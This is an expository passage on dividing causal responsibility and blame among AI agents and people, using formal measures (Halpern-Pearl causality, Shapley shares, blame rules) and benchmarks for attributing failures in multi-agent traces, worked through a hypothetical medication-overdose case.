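- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Part (a) is the but-for test, except that the analyst may also change the facts in W. Part (b) limits those changes by requiring that the outcome still occur when X keeps its actual value, even if the analyst makes only some of the changes in W and holds any of the variables in Z at their actual values. AC3 removes irrelevant details, so "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire.

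The missing flag passes the test if W contains the pharmacist's habit and the analyst supposes that the pharmacist did not have it. The child then gets the right dose if there is a flag and the overdose if there is not. The habit passes in the same way if the analyst supposes that there was a flag. The dropped unit passes without any other change, so all three are causes.

The result for the pharmacist depends on how much detail the model includes. Halpern gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Both throws are causes if the model includes only who threw, but Billy's is not a cause if the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle. Whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw only if Suzy doesn't throw. Part (b) then requires the bottle to shatter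 even if Billy's rock doesn't hit it, as in reality, but the bottle would not shatter because neither rock would hit it.

The pharmacist is in Billy's position. Let I be true if the pharmacist actually ignores a flag, so that I = ¬D ∧ H and harm = P ∧ (D ∨ I). This longer model predicts the same result as the original for every combination of the three failures. In the actual case, the variable I was false because there was no flag to ignore. To make the harm depend on the habit, the analyst has to suppose that the dosing agent raised a flag. Part (b) then requires that the overdose still occur even when I is held at false. It doesn't occur, so in the longer model the pharmacist's habit did not cause the overdose.

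Halpern accepts that people who agree on the definition can still disagree about the model. He counts this as an advantage because he thinks the model is what they should be arguing about. In the overdose case, the longer model seems better, since it includes a fact that the shorter one omits. Choosing it does not excuse the habit, which would have determined the outcome on any day when the dosing agent did raise a flag.

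### Degrees of responsibility

A cause in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a number. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a party's act, that party's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

and it is 0 if the act was not a cause. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

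In the short model of the overdose, the calculation is as follows:

- Dropped unit: the harm already depends on it, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.
- Missing flag: the pharmacist's habit has to change first, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2.
- Habit of ignoring flags: the missing flag has to change first, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2.

These numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of anything. Each describes how close one party came to being decisive.

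In the longer model, the pharmacist's degree of responsibility is 0 and the dosing agent's rises to 1. The definition lets the analyst add a flag while holding I at false, which means imagining a pharmacist who habitually ignores flags but does not ignore this one. The harm then depends on the flag alone. Chockler and Halpern suggest that analysts may want to rule out such unreasonable combinations, which returns the dosing agent's degree to 1/2.

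### Shapley shares

The Shapley value does divide a fixed total. It imagines that the failures occur one at a time, in every possible order, and credits the whole harm to the failure that completes it. A party's share is the average over all the orders. With three failures there are six orders:

| Order | Failure that completes the overdose |
|---|---|
| P, D, H | D |
| P, H, D | H |
| D, P, H | P |
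| D, H, P | P |
| H, P, D | P |
| H, D, P | P |

The dropped unit completes the overdose in four orders out of six, so the planning agent's share is 2/3. The dosing agent and the pharmacist get 1/6 each. For n parties the general formula is

share of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i, |S| is the number of parties in S, and v(S) is 1 if the failures in S are enough for the harm and 0 if they are not.

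The two measures give different numbers because they measure different things. In the forest fire example, if the fire needed both the match and the lightning, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If either was enough, each has a degree of 1/2. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each in both cases, since the two causes are interchangeable and the shares always add up to 1. The degree of responsibility therefore shows whether one party alone could have prevented the harm, which is useful to someone trying to prevent the next one. The Shapley value is more useful for splitting a bill. Because the Shapley value depends only on which combinations of failures produce harm, adding the variable I changes nothing, and the pharmacist still gets 1/6 for ignoring flags even though there were none.

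### Degree of blame

Both calculations use facts that the parties may not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations that the party considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it).

In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

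Suppose the pharmacist believed that 97 per cent of orders contain no error, 2 per cent contain an error with a flag, and 1 per cent contain an error without one. In the short model, the blame for ignoring flags on any one order is:

| Situation | Probability | Degree of responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Error with a flag | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Error without a flag | 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.005 |
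| Total | 1 | | 0.025 |

The degree of blame is low because most orders are fine, but that doesn't excuse the habit of not paying attention to the flags. Given these beliefs, a pharmacist who handles 1,000 orders should expect to let through about 20 overdoses that they would have caught by paying attention. Similarly, a person who fires a revolver with one loaded chamber in six has a degree of blame of only 1/6, even though the act is terrible.

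The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs are used. If the pharmacist learns that an order led to an overdose, but not whether there was a flag, the possibility of no error is ruled out. The other two possibilities now have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Chockler and Halpern also consider a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 if the doctor had no idea of the danger, but high relative to what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. They note that legal theories have variously used the beliefs a person had before acting, the beliefs the person should have had, and the beliefs the person had afterwards.

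In an ordinary negligence case, it seems right to assess blame using the beliefs the person should have had, since otherwise ignorance would always be an excuse. But then somebody has to decide what a competent pharmacist would have known, which the formula doesn't determine. Chockler and Halpern also say that their definition deliberately leaves out intentions and alternative actions, both of which moral judgment must consider. The degree of blame is therefore at most one part of blameworthiness.

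### Teams that make many decisions

An overdose is one event, whereas agents that work together all day make many decisions, each affecting the next. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study teams with a shared goal. At each step every member acts, the team receives a reward, and the situation changes according to known probabilities. A member's policy specifies how it acts in each situation.

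The quantity to divide is the team's inefficiency,

Δ = J(π\*) − J(π),

where J is the expected total reward, π is the team's actual set of policies, and π\* is the best possible set. For any group S within the team, Δ_S is the improvement that the group could achieve by changing its own policies while everyone else carried on as before. Triantafyllou and colleagues list properties that a good rule might have:

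- Validity: the total blame is never more than Δ.
- Efficiency: the total blame is exactly Δ.
- Rationality: no group S gets more blame than Δ_S.
- Symmetry: members who contribute equally get equal blame.
- Invariance: a member who could not improve any group's result gets none.
- Contribution monotonicity: a member's blame depends only on its marginal contributions to the inefficiency, and never falls when they rise.
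- Performance monotonicity: a member never gets more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team at least as well.
- Blackstone consistency: a member never gets more blame because the investigator is unsure how the team behaved.

The paper compares five rules. Under marginal contribution, each member's blame equals the improvement it could have made alone. The Shapley value averages a member's contribution over the orders in which members can be added, as above, while the Banzhaf index gives every group of other members equal weight. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without exceeding the limit for any group. Average participation, which the paper introduces, splits each group's possible improvement equally among the members who contribute to it, then averages over all groups.

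If the overdose counts as a loss of 1, the five rules give these results:

| Rule | Planning agent | Dosing agent | Pharmacist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Average participation | 1/3 | 4/21 | 4/21 | 5/7 |

The Banzhaf index assigns more blame than there is harm, and average participation leaves 2/7 of the harm unassigned. Marginal contribution seems sensible here only because one party could have prevented all the harm. In one of the paper's simulations, four agents move through a graph and earn a reward when enough of them choose the same level. When success required at least two agents to change their behaviour, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame. When any single agent could have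 fixed the problem, marginal contribution assigned too much. The Shapley value always assigned the full amount.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Their proof uses an example in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. It earns 0.9 for every other pair of choices.

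1. Suppose both choose 0. The team earns 0 and could have earned 2, so there are 2 units of blame. Either agent could have fixed the problem alone by choosing 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets 1.
2. Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead. The team earns 0.9, which is better, and there are 1.1 units of blame.
3. The second agent can no longer improve anything, because every pair in which the first agent chooses 1 earns 0.9. By invariance it gets no blame.
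4. By efficiency the first agent gets all 1.1. It improved the team's result, and its blame rose from 1 to 1.1.

Whether that is unfair is debatable. The first agent helped the team, but it also removed its partner's chance to rescue the situation, which could justify more blame. Performance monotonicity is easier to defend as an incentive, since a rule that penalises improvement gives agents a reason not to improve. The Shapley value lacks this property. In another simulation, a second agent could override a first agent's moves, incurring a penalty, and it planned using an estimate of the first agent's behaviour. The second agent's blame was lowest when this estimate was correct under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value.

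Blackstone consistency, the requirement that no agent be over-blamed, is named after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Investigators usually have to estimate how agents behave, and applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate typically over-blamed an agent in the simulations. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead consider every policy that fits the evidence and give each agent the lowest blame that any of these policies supports. This guarantees that no agent is over-blamed, as long as the true policies are among those considered.

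The cautious rules leave much of the blame unassigned. The cautious Shapley rule assigned less total blame as the investigator's uncertainty grew, and the cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned none even with modest uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that under-blaming also encourages bad behaviour. It could reward secrecy too, since a developer that kept poor records would make its agent's behaviour more uncertain and so lower its blame.

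### Agents that see only part of the situation

The rules above concern average performance, but an inquiry usually concerns one event. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) return to the actual causes of a particular outcome, for teams in which each agent sees only part of the situation and acts on what it has seen. They argue that existing definitions neglect how changing one agent's action would change what the others know.

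In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. A later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows other facts to be held only at their actual values, counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

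The but-for test also fails when an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is not yet poisoned. The assassin uses the first. Preventing the death would require changing both that action and what the assassin would then have done at the second chance. When applied to sets of actions, the test therefore identifies the cause of death as poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second.

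The new definition starts with a smallest set of actions whose change would have altered the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the altered scenario as in reality. Otherwise, it is only a background condition. The first poisoning is therefore the cause, and the assassin's behaviour at the second chance is a background condition.

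In the overdose case, one such set contains the missing flag and the pharmacist's response. If there had been a flag, the pharmacist would have seen something that was absent in the actual case, so the response becomes a background condition and only the missing flag is part of the cause. The longer Halpern–Pearl model gives the same result for the pharmacist in a different way, which is some reason to trust that result.

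Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a loophole in the degree of responsibility. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, but one who was determined to try again has a degree of only 1/2, because two actions would have to change for the outcome to change. The measure therefore rewards persistence. Their corrected formula gives both assassins a degree of 1 because it does not count an agent's own background actions.

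The paper tests how often the definitions disagree in a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. It uses games of five sizes, with 50 games of each size that one team failed to win. In games where that team took 12 actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition usually counted as causes at least two actions that the new definition's principles would treat as background, and the but-for test usually counted at least three. Correcting these errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50 to 112 per cent depending on the formula. The paper's own principles determine what counts as an error, so the experiment shows that the choice of definition matters but not which definition is right.

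Even simple events can have many causes. Under the new definition, a five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of causes and conditions. As the formulas used more of this information, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other.

The number of possibilities also makes the formulas slow to compute. An exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every combination of parties, which is 8 combinations for three parties and more than a million for twenty. Chockler and Halpern prove that calculating degrees of responsibility is in general at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The card-game experiments used exhaustive search and considered at most four actions at a time. In the 2021 graph simulation with four agents, the ordinary Shapley value took about 2 seconds and the cautious version took about 92 seconds. A long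 task with dozens of agents would need approximations.

### Agents that take their own responsibility into account

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In its example, two automated cars approach a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. Car 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car 2 has a 0.6 chance.

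For any group of cars, v is the probability of a crash if that group behaves as it actually did and every other car does its best to avoid one. Suppose neither car brakes. Then v is 1 for both cars together, 0.6 for car 1 alone, 0.2 for car 2 alone, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the empty group, in which both cars do their best. The degrees of responsibility are:

- Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
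- Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two cars' shares add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk that remained even if both cars did their best, and nobody is responsible for it. This is more plausible than Tibebu and Shemtaga's requirement that the shares always add up to one, because it leaves room for accidents. Car 1 gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. Car 2's share may be too small, since it perhaps should not have been going so fast on snow with such poor braking.

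Mu and Najib also claim that describing an outcome more broadly never lowers an agent's responsibility, provided the broader outcome is avoidable. An adapted version of one of their examples contradicts this. In it, a car that turns left at a junction will certainly be late, and a car that turns right has a 0.2 chance of being late. A car that turns left has a degree of responsibility of 1 for "turned left", but only 0.8 for "turned left or was late", because it might have been late even if it had turned right. The formula's result seems right here, and the claimed property seems wrong. The example also supports Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly.

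Mu and Najib then consider agents that care about their own responsibility. Each agent maximises

expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility,

where λ is the weight it puts on responsibility. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In their worked example, car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. However, those figures rest on a formula that gives no chance of a crash when neither car brakes, which contradicts the original example.

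The original crash probabilities lead to a different equilibrium. In the paper, car 1 gets 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, while car 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash subtracts 3 from car 1's payoff and 1 from car 2's. Car 1 always brakes, because braking has the higher payoff and is safer. Car 2 never brakes, because it gains 2 by driving on and, with car 1 braking, this adds only 0.08 to the probability of a crash. Car 2's degree of responsibility for not braking is 0.08 instead of 0.24, so with λ at 10 the penalty is 0.8. Car 2 would start to brake only if λ were above 24.

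One agent's care therefore reduces the penalty for another's carelessness. If a developer trained a dosing agent with such a penalty, the agent would have less reason to check for units the more reliably the planning agent supplied them. A designer who wants independent safeguards would have to reward each check for its own sake.

### What the formulas need from outside

Every formula needs a causal model, and small changes to the model can reverse the result. If the hospital expected pharmacists to recheck every dose, whether or not it was flagged, and reject bad orders, the pharmacist's approval of this order would be a but-for cause with a degree of 1, compared with 0 in the longer model.

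Agents that behave partly at random make the model harder to establish. Suppose a dosing agent flags half of all missing units whichever of two instructions it receives. The choice of instruction might make no difference to any order, or it might reverse the result for every order. Both possibilities fit the same statistics, but they imply different answers about whether the other instruction would have saved this child. Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with the problem by assuming a particular class of models. Rerunning the agents with one thing changed can also help engineers estimate such counterfactuals.

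The formulas also need a baseline for what each party should have done. The calculations above assume that the dosing agent should have raised a flag. If it should instead have refused any weight without a unit, the pharmacist's habit no longer matters and harm = P ∧ D, where D now stands for the failure to refuse. The Shapley shares become 1/2 for each agent and 0 for the pharmacist. The stricter duty triples the dosing agent's share, although the events are the same.

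A formula based only on results can also measure blame against a strange baseline. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash between a driver who ignored a stop sign and one who kept to the speed limit. If the law-abiding driver would probably have avoided the crash by speeding, and the other driver could not have avoided it by acting differently, a rule based purely on consequences gives more blame to the law-abiding driver. A rule based on duties would not, but someone has to specify what those duties are.

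Finally, the analyst has to decide who counts as a party. When the two agents and the pharmacist count as three parties, the agents' Shapley shares add up to 5/6. If one company had made both agents and counted as a single party, its failures alone would be enough to cause the harm, so its share would be 1 and the pharmacist's 0. A company could therefore reduce its total share by presenting its product as two separate agents. The hospital and the developers have no share unless the analyst includes them. If AI systems cannot be blameworthy and have no money, the planning agent's 2/3 has to pass to its developer, the hospital or both, and none of these formulas determines how.

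## Tests of finding the failing agent in a written record

The formulas for dividing responsibility start from a known sequence of events. After a real failure, somebody has to reconstruct that sequence, usually from a trace, the stored record of what the agents received, wrote and did. A trace can run to more than a hundred steps, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that the consequences of an early bad decision may only become visible many steps later. Since 2025 researchers have tested whether language models can identify from the trace of a failed run which agent was responsible and at which step, a task they call failure attribution. They compare the models' replies with an answer key.

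### The decisive step

Most of this work uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let τ be the trace of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if

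Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

Several mistakes in one trace can meet this condition, in which case the earliest counts as the answer.

In the overdose case, the planning agent made a decisive error when it lost the unit. The dosing agent's failure to raise a flag is also decisive, although it failed the but-for test, because Zhang and colleagues adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness", and a pharmacist who behaved correctly would have acted on a flag. If pharmacists should recheck every dose, the approval is a third decisive error. The definition picks out the planning agent only because it acted first, which suits an engineer who wants to repair the source of the trouble. But the first to act may not have contributed most, and the child's family might care more about the last party who could have stopped the order.

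Researchers score the replies in two ways. Agent accuracy is the percentage of traces for which the model names the same agent as the answer key, and step accuracy is the percentage for which it names the same step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because there are fewer agents than steps. A model can also name the right agent but point to a step where that agent did nothing wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a test on long traces in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, named the right agent 59.8 per cent of the time and the right step 6.9 per cent. The paper concludes that a model judging traces this way "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason". Step accuracy is the better guide for assigning blame, because an accusation has to identify what the agent did wrong.

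### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used collection, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. The agents were answering general questions that required browsing the web, reading files or calculating. In 126 runs, a program assembled a team of agents for each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

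Three experts wrote the answer key. They divided the traces among themselves, and for each trace one expert named a single agent, a single step and a reason. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They discussed these until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total. The key therefore records what the experts believed would have happened if one step had gone differently.

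Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of prompting a model:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent. Each figure is the average of two tests, one in which the model was given the correct answer to the original question and one in which it was not.

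| Method | Agent, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, short traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the failing agent when it read the whole trace at once, but hardly better than chance at naming the step where the failure occurred, whatever the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing an agent requires an overview of everyone's behaviour, whereas finding a step requires attention to detail, which the model loses in a long text. On the longest traces, step accuracy fell almost to zero. When answers within five steps of the correct one were accepted, the best score on long traces rose to 43 per cent.

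The methods did better on the collection as a whole. For Magentic-One, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors. A developer can use this result to decide which agent to improve first. It doesn't help much after a single incident, because the agent that usually fails may have done nothing wrong in that incident.

### Newer models

Current models are considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of Who&When. Step accuracy was between 43 and 52 per cent on short traces, where GPT-5.6 Terra did best, and between 25 and 39 per cent on long ones, where Opus 4.8 did best. The highest agent accuracy on long traces was 82 per cent, by Opus 5. The percentages are consistent with test sets of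 about 63 short traces and 28 long ones. The ranking of the models means little with sets this small, since a single long trace changes a score by almost four points.

A method can also score well by exploiting patterns in where the labelled errors fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares published methods with rules that ignore the content of the trace. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right for 16 per cent of the short traces, and always naming the last step is right for 12 per cent of the long ones. On long traces, the last-step rule beats all three prompting methods in the table above. The best published scores in the comparison are 52 per cent on short traces and 28 per cent on long ones, so the better methods do gain some accuracy from reading the trace.

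The same check gives a very different result for AI agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. In three groups of these runs, always naming the last step was right between 67 and 96 per cent of the time and beat every method that Naagarajan and Streif tried. Most of these agents had failed by giving up. Only 66 of the 596 failures in the largest group contained a step that put success out of reach. For the others, the answer key listed the point where the agent gave up, because the key required a step for every failure. Omissions make the task difficult because they have no step of their own. In the dosing agent's case, a trace would show only an ordinary calculation and no flag.

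Errors that researchers insert are much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program that compares the words and word fragments in each step. It found the exact step where the error occurred in 91 per cent of traces from Who&When Pro, a collection of successful runs that researchers made fail by inserting an error, but in only 27 per cent of a collection of natural failures. The lower figure is the relevant one for real incidents, because they are natural failures.

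### Tracing how an error spreads

A model that reads a trace from top to bottom has to work out for itself which steps depended on which. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, make this a separate stage. Their method, DeFA, works as follows:

1. It links steps that belong together, such as a request to a tool and the tool's result, or a figure and the later calculation that used it. For long traces, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.
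2. It lists steps that may have broken a requirement of the task, including steps where an agent left out something necessary.
3. For each suspicious step, it traces where the information came from and whether later steps used, worsened or corrected the result.
4. A language model compares the candidates and picks the one whose correction would have saved the run.

In one Who&When trace, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. An agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA traced the table from step 12 to step 16 and found that the information was available but the second agent had misread it. It attributed the failure to step 16, as the experts had.

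Using the language model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the correct step in 52.7 per cent of the 184 traces and the correct agent in 72.3 per cent. The best of seven other methods identified the correct step in 43.5 per cent with the same model. When the model read the whole trace at once, it identified the correct step in 17.9 per cent. Some of its errors may have come from miscounting steps rather than misunderstanding the trace, because its answer was within one step of the correct one in 46.7 per cent of traces.

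Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA with parts of the method removed. When the final judge had the same candidate steps but no links showing how errors spread, step accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent. Even with the links, DeFA found the right step only 17.2 per cent of the time on traces of 33 steps or more. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar method and reports markedly lower step accuracy than agent accuracy for every method it compares.

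In the overdose case, such links would connect "44 pounds" in the child's record to "44" with no unit in the planning agent's message, and then to the dose. They would show where the unit disappeared, which is probably the most useful thing an investigator could learn from the trace, whoever turns out to be to blame.

### Information that models hold but do not state

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model that names the wrong step might still hold information about the right one. They used seven small open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. As a model processes a trace, it computes a long list of numbers for each step. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to tell the failing step from the others.

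On short traces, the probes found the right step between 37 and 48 per cent of the time. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe was right 47.6 per cent of the time and the best prompt 14.3 per cent. On long traces, the figures were 28.6 and 7.1 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probe and prompt a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

They then tried to get the models to use the information with a technique they call grafting. They looked for the parts of a model whose attention most often falls on the failing step, and for the parts that most influence the answer it writes. During a run, grafting picks a step by a vote across the first group and pushes the second group towards it. For Qwen 7B, this raised step accuracy from 14.3 to 30.2 per cent on short traces, but only from 7.1 to 10.7 per cent on long ones.

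These results show that the models' internal numbers are useful for finding errors, but not that the models "know" the answer in any strong sense. The probes were trained on traces with the failing step marked, and the prompted models were not. Training alone can achieve a lot on this task. After similar training, Duan and colleagues' program, which contains no language model, found the exact step in 37 per cent of the short Who&When traces. A probe can also learn patterns in the answer key, such as which positions the experts tended to choose. When prompted, the larger commercial models already score about as well as the probes do on small models, and nobody outside the companies can check whether they have a similar gap.

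Even an accurate probe would be of limited use in a dispute, because it scores each step without explaining the score. If it identified a developer's agent as the one that failed, the developer would have no reasoning to challenge.

### MP-Bench and the case for several answers

All the scores so far are based on the assumption that each trace has one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their main example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first and blames the step where they wrote code instead. Another considers code a reasonable start and blames a different step.

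To find out how common such differences are, In and colleagues built MP-Bench, a set of 289 traces from 121 system configurations. The questions and the two kinds of agent team are like those in Who&When. Hand-designed systems produced 169 of the traces, averaging 33 steps, and automatically assembled teams produced the other 120, averaging 8. After interviews and trial tasks, In and colleagues hired three experts whose experience ranged from 5 to more than 10 years. Each expert read every trace and decided whether each step contributed to the failure. For each step they marked, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours. Unlike the Who&When experts, they worked separately and never had to agree.

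The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and one expert alone marked 56.1 per cent. The rate at which one expert marked a step and another did not reached about 60 per cent for some pairs. These figures probably overstate the disagreement about what mattered most. The experts marked every step they considered faulty, so two of them could agree on the main mistake and still differ over several small ones. Even so, the figures suggest that other experts would have disagreed with many of the decisions reached by discussion for Who&When's answer key.

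In and colleagues ranked the steps in each trace by how many experts had marked them. A model then read the trace three times, and they ranked the steps from its replies in the same way. The score compares the two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, with extra credit for putting the most widely marked steps first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on one standard version of the score, with 0.44 for the hand-designed systems and 0.79 for the automatic ones. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to about 0.50 and 0.82.

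From this, In and colleagues conclude that language models can do the task and that earlier studies underestimated them by accepting only one answer. This is only partly convincing. A key with one answer will reject some reasonable replies, but MP-Bench also used newer models than the 2025 study, let each model answer three times, and gave partial credit. More importantly, the best step accuracy on Who&When has risen from 14 per cent to more than 50 while its answer key still has one answer per trace, so the single-answer key cannot explain why earlier scores were that much lower. Weak models and simple prompts must account for much of the original problem. A cleaner test would score the same replies twice, once against a single agreed step and once against every step that any expert marked.

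### Whether several answers are enough to assign blame

A ranked list of suspicious steps is probably more useful to an engineer than a single answer, because the engineer can start at the top and fix several things, and wrongly suspecting a step wastes only a little time. But a ranked list is not enough for someone who has to decide which of two companies compensates a family.

A trace might have several answers for two reasons. One is that several things went wrong. In TRAIL, another collection of human-labelled traces, Naagarajan and Streif count more than one labelled error in 81 per cent of 143 traces. The lost unit and the missing flag are an example, and naming both involves no uncertainty. The other is that people disagree about what an agent ought to have done. One expert might think that a dosing agent should refuse any weight without a unit, while another thinks it may assume kilograms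 unless told otherwise. More evidence about the events won't settle that disagreement. The same choice of standard tripled the dosing agent's Shapley share in the earlier calculation.

MP-Bench's ranking combines these two kinds of disagreement into one number. If two experts out of three mark the lost unit and two out of three mark the missing flag, the steps rank equally, but the two developers aren't necessarily equally to blame. The ranking measures how many experts objected to a step, not how much difference the step made or how serious the lapse was. The experts' notes on what each agent should have done are more useful for assigning blame, because they state the standard each expert applied, which a hospital, a regulator or a court could argue about directly.

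*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different AI judges can attribute failures differently, even when given identical inputs and the same definitions of failure. A company that wanted to avoid blame could try several models and present the most favourable verdict.

### Naming the kind of failure

Another approach is to classify the failure. MAST, a list researchers drew up from traces of multi-agent systems, has 14 types of failure in three groups, which roughly cover failures to follow the task or role, failures between agents and failures to check the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to its own agents' traces. The most common types included disobeying the task's instructions (11.8 per cent), accepting a wrong result after checking it (9.1 per cent) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8 per cent). Withholding relevant information accounted for 0.8 per cent.

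In the overdose case, the planning agent withheld information when it dropped the unit, and the dosing agent failed to ask for clarification. These labels describe the lapses well and suggest different repairs. The planning agent's developer should change what the agent sends, and the dosing agent's developer should change what the agent accepts. But the labels don't show which lapse mattered more.

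MAST also fits less well when the agents come from different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of MAST's failure types, such as losing the conversation history, assume that the agents share one process. The paper adds types that arise only when agents serve different principals or keep private information, such as when agents never discover another agent's capability. It also argues that some familiar failures, such as not asking for clarification, become worse across such a boundary.

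The main collections differ in what must be identified and in who decided the correct answers. Larger collections such as TracerTraj and Aegis were labeled by programs, and In and colleagues preferred a small one labeled by experts. The size of Who&When Pro is from *ReCast* (2026).

| Collection | Traces | Who decided the answers | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Three experts, who discussed doubtful cases until they agreed | One agent and one step |
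| MP-Bench | 289 | Three experts working separately | Every step that any expert marked, ranked by agreement |
| TRAIL | 143 | People | Every error they found, about four per trace |
| MAST | 1,600 | People and automated labelling | Types of failure, with no step |
| TracerTraj | 2,500 | A program | One step |
| Aegis | 9,500 | A program | The agent at fault, with no step |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Researchers who inserted the error | Usually one agent and one step |

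### What a trace leaves out

Most of these traces contain only AI agents, which are mostly answering test questions. Nobody in them approves an order, ignores a warning or works under pressure from a manager. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge a chain that includes people. The scores also come from runs that the researchers already knew had failed. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a model to decide whether customer-service runs had succeeded, it called 99 per cent of them failures.

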